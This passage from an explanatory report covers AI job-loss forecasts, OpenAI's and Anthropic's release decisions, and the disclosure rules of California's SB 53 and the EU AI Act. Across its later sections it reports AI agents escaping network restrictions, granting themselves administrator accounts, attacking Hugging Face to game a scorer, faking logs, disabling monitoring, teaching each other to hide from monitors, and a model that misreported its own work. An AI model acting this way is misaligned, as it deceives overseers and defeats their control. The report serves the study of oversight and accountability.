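| Extreme | Growth reaches 15% a year | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

Amodei's prediction is closest to the extreme scenario. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed American adults, the median answers matched the substantial scenario. The researchers thank Cunningham for comments on an earlier version of their paper, so he was still contributing to research on this subject a year after leaving OpenAI.

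Anthropic has also released unflattering results about its own products. Saunders describes an experiment in which junior engineers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, finished tasks not much faster than others and understood the work less well. Anthropic is also selective about what it publishes, and Saunders points out that an internal employee survey became public in April 2026 only through a leak. But on the evidence so far, Anthropic is more willing than OpenAI to publish research that could embarrass it.

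### Who gains from an alarming forecast

A company can benefit from forecasting heavy job losses, so the company with the gloomier forecast is not necessarily the more honest one. AI that can do the work of half of all junior office staff would be worth a great deal to employers and investors. Alarm can also lead to regulation that established companies can afford more easily than new competitors can. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Saunders, who is more sympathetic, thinks Anthropic's brand depends partly on publishing bad results.

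OpenAI has a more obvious interest in reassuring people about jobs. Landymore points to the billions of dollars invested in the company and to its reported plans to sell shares to the public, which anger over lost jobs could threaten. But a motive to publish a forecast does not make the forecast wrong. Korinek and colleagues describe their model in enough detail for other economists to change its assumptions, which protects against bias better than guessing which company is more sincere.

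AI companies are hiring independent economists who could have provided another check. Chad Jones and Anton Korinek have joined Anthropic, and Alexander Imas has joined Google, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. Molly Kinder, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, expects such recruits to push their employers to release more data. She also warns that the public will lose out if the recruits can't speak freely, because few experts both know the technology this well and have its trust.

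### Has the predicted harm appeared?

The best evidence of harm concerns young workers. Unemployment among new American graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up from 4% three years earlier, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. That rise alone is weak evidence about AI's effect, since it covers graduates in every field and much else changed over the same period.

Three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, use a more careful design. They use payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of Americans, to compare young workers in "exposed" jobs, which AI could largely do, with young workers in other jobs at the same firms. In August 2026, they reported an employment gap of about 19% for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs. A firm would have a gap of that size if, for example, its young staff in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 77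 while its other young staff fell from 100 to 95.

Comparing workers within a firm rules out causes that affect the whole firm, such as falling sales, but not causes particular to the jobs exposed to AI. Many technology companies, for instance, hired too many programmers during the pandemic and would have recruited fewer junior programmers afterwards even without AI.

However, an analysis published on 14 October 2026 by Yale's Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. The two findings are compatible if the damage is limited to a small group. Suppose, for illustration, that young people in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of all workers. A 19% shortfall among them would reduce total employment by only about 0.4%, which would be easy to miss. Brynjolfsson,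 Chandar and Chen titled their own update "No Widespread Displacement".

Amodei's prediction had a range of one to five years. One year has passed without job losses close to the scale he described, but the five-year end is not until 2030. The gap of 19% among the youngest workers in exposed jobs could be the beginning of what he predicted, or it could get no worse.

Part of the disagreement comes from how economists decide which jobs are exposed to AI. Brookings notes that existing measures conflict, and that the most exposed occupations may change as AI improves. OpenAI can help more than almost anyone because it can see what people use ChatGPT for and how that changes from month to month. Regular figures on use by occupation would probably be more useful to outside economists than a long-run forecast, and OpenAI could publish them before it has a solution to unemployment.

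## When a prediction led a developer to hold back

Developers sometimes act on a prediction before anyone outside the company is harmed. Meta says it cancelled a chatbot product in 2025 because of bad red-teaming results. OpenAI and Anthropic have also limited or cancelled releases, and they publicly announced most of these decisions at the time.

### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI describes its process in the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that feeds one person's delusions therefore falls outside it. For dangers that fall inside, such as large cyberattacks, there are four steps:

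1. Threshold: OpenAI describes in advance what a dangerous model could do. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.
2. Evidence: Staff run automated tests, each with a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper testing.
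3. Safeguards: If the group thinks the model has crossed the threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work and what risk remains.
4. Release: The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

Tests rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a company cannot try the model on real hospitals and power stations. OpenAI therefore sometimes applies the safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model needs them. This makes sense if the possible disaster from missing safeguards outweighs the nuisance of unnecessary ones.

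### How OpenAI's cyber rating rose

| Date | Model | OpenAI's published assessment | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High, but later models should cross it soon | Released it without a High rating |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | Limited automated access and high-risk cyber uses |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Cannot rule out Critical | Paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls |
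| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical | Restricted the most advanced cyber functions |

In November, OpenAI publicly forecast that its models would cross the High threshold "in the near future". It gave no date or probability, so nobody can score the forecast precisely. But companies with poorly defended networks had almost three months' notice.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the February decision. OpenAI staff had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI had a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Passing them didn't prove the model was High, because the test networks lacked the active defenders and clutter of real ones.

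The decision seems to have been close. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had missed a High rating because it was not consistent enough. The new model did no better at finding flaws, and it scored 90% on the consistency test, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran that test three times on each of 34 problems, so the gap was about three successes in 102 attempts.

Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* reports that OpenAI gave the model to paying ChatGPT users but delayed full API access, which would have let other software run the model automatically on a large scale. OpenAI also restricted high-risk cybersecurity work.

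Astra led to the larger change. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that the model might be Critical, and said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Few predictions in these cases have reached the public so quickly.

OpenAI then collected stronger evidence, which it summarised in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

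Before release, OpenAI trained Astra to resist people who try to trick it into helping with attacks. When tested, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests would still get past these refusals, OpenAI also relies on filters, monitoring and limits on who can use the advanced functions. It released Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after saying that it could not rule out Critical.

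OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer. The pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI was responding largely to a harm that had already happened rather than to a prediction. The stricter controls on Astra are a better example of acting on a test finding, because OpenAI says Astra had no part in the attack.

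### A biology rating and a restricted model

OpenAI had used the same approach for biology a year earlier. In June 2025 it announced that its models were nearing the High threshold and listed the safeguards it was preparing. In July, again as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online, as High in biology, so it released the product with extra protections against misuse. OpenAI has treated later models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, the same way.

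In April 2026, Anthropic went further and offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Those organisations could use it to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The public had first heard of the danger in late March, when Fortune reported on a leaked draft of an Anthropic post that described the model and its unusual cybersecurity risks. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model.

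Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that Astra may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. This is right only if it refers to slowing a model's development, because Anthropic had already restricted the release of Mythos Preview for much the same reason.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

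On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the security concerns behind the decision came from OpenAI's own researchers.

The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also more often went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its assigned task and keeping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models.

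A more persistent agent is more useful until it meets a barrier it should respect. For example, if a user asks for a report and the agent lacks a password it needs, it might look for someone else's. OpenAI's agents had done similar things during the summer, so its researchers had good reason to take the results seriously.

According to OpenAI, the decision to reject GPT-6.1 Astra depended on what the model tended to do rather than on a new capability threshold. The High and Critical levels describe only what a model can do. OpenAI did not announce the test findings until it announced the decision, and it published no scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would reject another model with the same results.

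Holding back may also have been a fairly small sacrifice for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to find the cause of the problems and train future GPT-6 models from the same base. Even so, the cancellation is the clearest recent case of a developer recording a problem, passing it to people who could act and withholding the whole product.

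### Was the biological danger real?

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives novices (people with only basic training) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide.

In the written tests reported in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, all the models that OpenAI compared beat the median expert's 22.1% on questions about problems in virology experiments, but none reached the median expert's 42% on open-ended questions about laboratory procedures. Written tests like these also don't show whether a beginner could carry out a model's instructions by hand.

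A randomised trial tested this more directly. It compared 153 novices working in a biology laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. There was no significant difference between the groups on the main measure. This is some evidence that these models gave beginners less practical help than developers feared.

However, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If the two groups were equal, each had about 76 people. If 10% of novices succeeded without AI and 15% with it, the trial would produce about eight successes in one group and eleven in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. That increase might still be dangerous if millions of people had access to the model.

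The result also applies only to the models tested. OpenAI had to decide in July 2025, and it claimed only that it could not rule out the danger. The trial makes the danger look smaller in hindsight, but it doesn't make the precaution unreasonable. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would be much more useful.

### Why a quiet year proves little

If no major attack is traced to a restricted model, the restrictions may have worked. It is also possible that the model was never dangerous enough, that no capable attacker was interested, or that someone used it in an attack and nobody traced the attack to it.

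Suppose a model has a 2% chance of contributing to a major attack each year without restrictions, and a 1% chance with them. (These figures are invented.) A quiet year is then 98% likely without restrictions and 99% likely with them, so seeing one barely helps to tell whether they made a difference. For the evidence to favour the restrictions by 20 to 1, there would have to be about 295 quiet years in a row:

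(0.99 / 0.98)^295 ≈ 20

Developers can get better evidence by testing the safeguards directly. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a simulated test with hard tasks and tempting targets outside the assignment. When OpenAI told it to develop attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This suggests the new training helped. But OpenAI designed the test itself, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

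### Rules for release and attacks from testing

No decision about release would have prevented the main attacks of 2026, because they happened during tests in which OpenAI and Anthropic left out safeguards that they use in their public products.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High in cybersecurity needs protections against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. In February 2026 safety experts accused OpenAI of skipping this step for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the rule applies only to models that can also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could.

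The framework's wording partly supports both sides. In the entry on cybersecurity, OpenAI requires the protections for any model rated High, without conditions, and mentions long-range autonomy only when describing the danger. But a separate entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model is rated High or Critical, which suggests that OpenAI saw the two as linked. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already qualified the requirement with the word "probably". The experts had the better argument on a plain reading of the cybersecurity entry, but OpenAI should have written the rule more clearly.

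By July 2026 the disagreement was about the higher threshold, Critical. Nolan reported in Fortune that month that several experts said the models that attacked Hugging Face appeared to have reached it already, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt their development. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the definition. Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project agreed, but pointed out that one version of the test requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether these agents had.

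The experts' case is stronger under the other version, which covers a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. The agents chose a target and reached it through several systems without a person directing them. But they used passwords that people had left exposed, and hundreds of agents worked together, while OpenAI defines the threshold for a single model. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered the models Critical. In September it said Astra was the first model it had rated Critical, but it has not published a separate rating for the internal research model.

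The attack also exposed a gap in the evidence. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that developers' published tests may not reflect how they use models internally (reported in Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He did not name a particular test, but customers who read about a model's refusals in ChatGPT learn little about how it would behave as an agent with those refusals removed and access to a company's network.

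OpenAI has since extended its precautions to earlier stages. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should be required to document the risks before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Ideally, the document would be a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

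Another escape tested the new approach in September, when an agent in training got round OpenAI's network restrictions. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI says it can now stop further output from a research run within 35 seconds of an order. But someone must first recognise the problem and give that order, which OpenAI's staff did not do when they saw the June alert.

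### When companies change their own promises

A company can usually rewrite its own safety framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped this commitment and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while a careless one continues, the careless one may reach a dangerous capability first, and the pause could leave the world worse off. But competitors are usually close behind at the frontier, so a promise to pause only with a significant lead may seldom apply. Anthropic also weakened its promise as its models were becoming more dangerous, when the promise was most likely to constrain it.

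Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview less than two months later, so a company can hold back without such a promise. But outsiders then have to rely on the company's judgement in each case, and can't accuse it of breaking a rule it has removed.

OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm that the rival has done this and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

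A company can also leave a rule unfinished until it needs to apply it. In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified what safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, and said it expected to update its framework before it had such a model. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical and that the model's safeguards were sufficient. The safeguards may well have been good, but OpenAI was working out the standard while preparing to sell a model that had to meet it.

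On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all leading developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Common rules would answer the best argument for Anthropic's change, because a careful company would no longer fall behind its competitors by waiting. The rules would work only if someone could check the evidence and stop a company whose evidence was inadequate.

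### Staff fears about unreleased models

In November 2026, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The Axios article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

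The sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it to satisfy human monitors. If the sources are right, this behavior would weaken the chain-of-thought monitoring that OpenAI expanded after the July attack.

The concern is likely widespread, given the number of sources. But the published account gives no test results and doesn't identify the models that alarmed people, so it is much better evidence of what staff believed than of how dangerous the models were. A result such as "the model misled its monitor in 12 of 100 tests" (an invented figure) would let other researchers ask how the company ran the tests and whether a new safeguard had lowered the rate. The fears are at least plausible, since OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier, partly because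 it deceived users.

In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that staff hold these views. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Some of the people Mills interviewed want developers to keep their most capable models for internal use. This would stop criminals from using them through a public product, but the company's own agents could still break out. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted this point: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

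## What the law requires developers to record, keep and disclose

Since 1 January 2026, large AI developers have had to tell California about the risks of models that they use only internally. This duty comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first American law on the safety of frontier models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies get the power to check. So far, the state has relied on trusting companies much more than on checking what they do.

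### Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the bill's duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law is about "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

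- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human supervision
- escape the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes ChatGPT's effect on suicidal users, Meta's romantic chatbots, forecasts of job losses, and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, where no AI system acted on its own. California has since filled part of the gap. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that SB 1119, signed in September 2026, requires independent child-safety audits for companies that run companion chatbots.

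### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, when it uses outside evaluators, how it responds to incidents and how it manages the risks of internal use. The company must review the framework every year. The company may weaken the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

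The second public document is the transparency report, which developers must publish by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement.

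The company can keep the full assessment internal. If a 60-page assessment listed three ways an agent might escape and recorded that two of the five reviewers opposed the release, the company could probably comply by publishing a paragraph on the risk and the assessment's overall conclusion, without mentioning the two reviewers. It cannot make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

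Companies can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The five-year requirement applies only to passages cut from a published document. SB 53 sets no retention period for test logs, on-call tickets or unpublished assessments. A company that expects a lawsuit must still preserve relevant evidence, but by then it may already have deleted some.

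### What developers must tell the state

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. OpenAI therefore never had to publish one for the internal research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of such models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. If a developer gets a worrying result the day after sending its summary, the state may not hear about it for almost three months.

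According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to remove internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and make the summaries confidential.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. It need not include the date of the first warning sign or what the company had predicted, the facts most relevant to whether the company could have prevented the harm.

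The Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal that also accepts incident reports from the public. The moderator of the German wiki could in theory have used it.

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from public-records requests. Officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised totals for the incidents it has reviewed. The law requires no such report on the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn anything from them.

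A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent.

### Did OpenAI have to report its agents?

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The table applies them to three events at OpenAI in 2026: agents reaching the internet on 26 May, the network scan that set off an alert on 27 June, and the attack on Hugging Face.

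| Kind of incident | 26 May | 27 June | 11–13 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury | No | No | No |
| Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No | No | Probably not |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | No | No | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Doubtful | Unclear | Arguably yes |

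SB 53 counts the July attack as a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, though most people would call it one regardless. This limit was deliberate, since according to the Assembly's analysis, legislators had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm.

The attack does not seem to count as harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk. The definition of a catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks without human supervision, but it also includes thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and nothing published suggests damage on that scale. "Materialization" could be read more broadly, to include any such conduct however little damage it does. But a developer might then have to report an agent that stole ten dollars, so the narrower reading seems better.

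A model's deception is reportable even if it harms nobody. The requirement applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

On 26 May the agents broke a rule by getting around OpenAI's network restrictions, but this did not necessarily involve deceiving anyone. In late June they gave themselves permanent administrator accounts. This is closer to deception, because an intruder might do the same to stay unnoticed, but creating an unauthorised account isn't always deceptive.

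The July incident is the strongest case. The San Francisco news site Mission Local, describing METR's investigation, reports that agents faked parts of their activity logs. They also attacked Hugging Face, largely to learn how to fool the software that scored their test. Both actions look like attempts to mislead OpenAI about what the agents were doing.

The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and ExploitGym is designed to elicit hacking, not falsified logs. This weakens one reply OpenAI could make, that all this happened during an evaluation. In the July statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI said the models were "being internally tested on a benchmark of cyber capabilities".

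OpenAI has a better argument about whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased" catastrophic risk, because SB 53 doesn't say how to measure the increase. Hundreds of agents attacking an outside company together surely make a billion-dollar attack seem more likely. But the agents were running without the usual safeguards and trying to pass a test, so OpenAI could say that the attack revealed little about its public products. There is still a good case that OpenAI had to report the July attack, but a much weaker one for the earlier events.

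If the June alert had been reportable, OpenAI would have had until 12 July, the second day of the attack, to report it. The deadline for reporting the attack itself would have been 4 August, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials. Legislators left open whether a company "discovers" an incident when an engineer sees it or only when its lawyers decide that it meets the definition.

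### Did OpenAI file a report?

No SB 53 report from OpenAI about these events has become public. Because such reports are confidential, this doesn't show that OpenAI filed none.

California officials thought OpenAI didn't have to report the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office said SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company ...". Neither statement shows whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

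Snow gave his answer 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports, so he may not have known about the faked logs. Cal OES would have good reason to look at the question again.

At the same hearing, Anthropic's Kyla Guru described the three break-ins by her company's models (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Mission Local writes that SB 53 did not cover those incidents or the German wiki either. That is less certain for the wiki, because OpenAI's agents taught each other there to hide from human monitors. This was deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, although its connection to a catastrophic risk is again unclear.

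A later discovery might fit the definition better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California stated in its lawsuit that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If any agent did this by deception during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply.

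The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. But the attorney general alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If those policies are part of OpenAI's published framework, breaking them would violate SB 53 even if the company had no incident to report.

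Some of the people involved now want stricter rules. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 the company called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

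### Protection for employees who raise the alarm

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a danger, but it protects only "covered" employees, whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but the law does not list the press.

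The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company is breaking SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk creates "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The second condition is hard to meet. An engineer might correctly predict that agents will break into another company and copy its data, but have no reason to expect 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 would then protect the engineer only if the warning revealed a violation, such as the company ignoring its own framework.

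Legislators also removed contractors from the protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The word "illusion" overstates the problem a little, since covered employees gained rights and everyone else can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. But an employee outside the safety teams who sees a danger that breaks no law has little protection under SB 53. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring may have been in this position, depending on their jobs.

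If a covered employee sues and shows that their warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a high standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report. OpenAI's own policy on raising concerns sets no such deadline, so SB 53 adds one for covered employees who report a catastrophic risk through this channel.

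The quarterly reports could also be valuable evidence later. OpenAI says its leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' message board in early July. A company would find it harder to say this about a warning its directors had received in a quarterly report.

It is unclear how well these rights work in practice. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR, but no court has ruled on the allegation. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information about the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed.

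### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

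New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors.

| Law | What developers write | Who sees it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports | Public: framework and transparency reports. Cal OES: the rest | Cal OES reviews incident reports; the attorney general can sue |
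| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Safety framework, a detailed report on each model, incident reports | The Commission's AI Office; the public may get summaries | The AI Office and, in most cases, independent evaluators |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework and incident reports, much as in California | Public: framework. A new state office: incident reports | The new office; the attorney general can sue |
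| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety rules similar to California's | Outside auditors, among others | Outside auditors |

The report that the EU's code requires for each model comes closest to a written risk prediction. A company that signs the code must send the AI Office its justification for accepting the model's remaining risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this document. If a model later causes harm, the AI Office can compare what happened with what the company expected, whereas California's officials may have only a summary.

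European rules also require developers to keep records longer. Signatories must keep their main documents for at least ten years after releasing a model, and records of serious incidents for at least five years.

Under the AI Act, a single death can be a serious incident if a model led to it directly or indirectly, even without a loss of control. A suicide connected to a chatbot could therefore be reportable in Europe but not in California. Under the code, companies have ten days to report a death after learning that their model was involved, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In New York, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred.

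If the European five-day limit had applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it. But the AI Act covers models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI could argue that the Act doesn't apply because it never meant to release the model that ran most of the agents. That argument is weaker because the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that governments still disagree on key definitions and questions of scope, which can determine whether a developer has to report an attack like this one.

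The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

A developer that chooses its own investigators can also limit what they examine. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated the incident. Illinois's requirement to hire auditors would help only if the developer couldn't limit their work in the same way.

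California took a smaller step in September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits, while AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws should make it easier to find a trustworthy auditor, but SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to hire one.

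### What investors are entitled to know

Securities law can require developers to disclose information that safety laws let them keep confidential. A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must describe the material risks to its business in its offering documents, meaning the risks a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors can sue if the description is misleading.

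Companies often warn that something bad "could" happen, which can mislead investors if it already has. In 2018 Google found a software flaw that had exposed private data from users of its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over this, and Alphabet later agreed to settle for $350 million.

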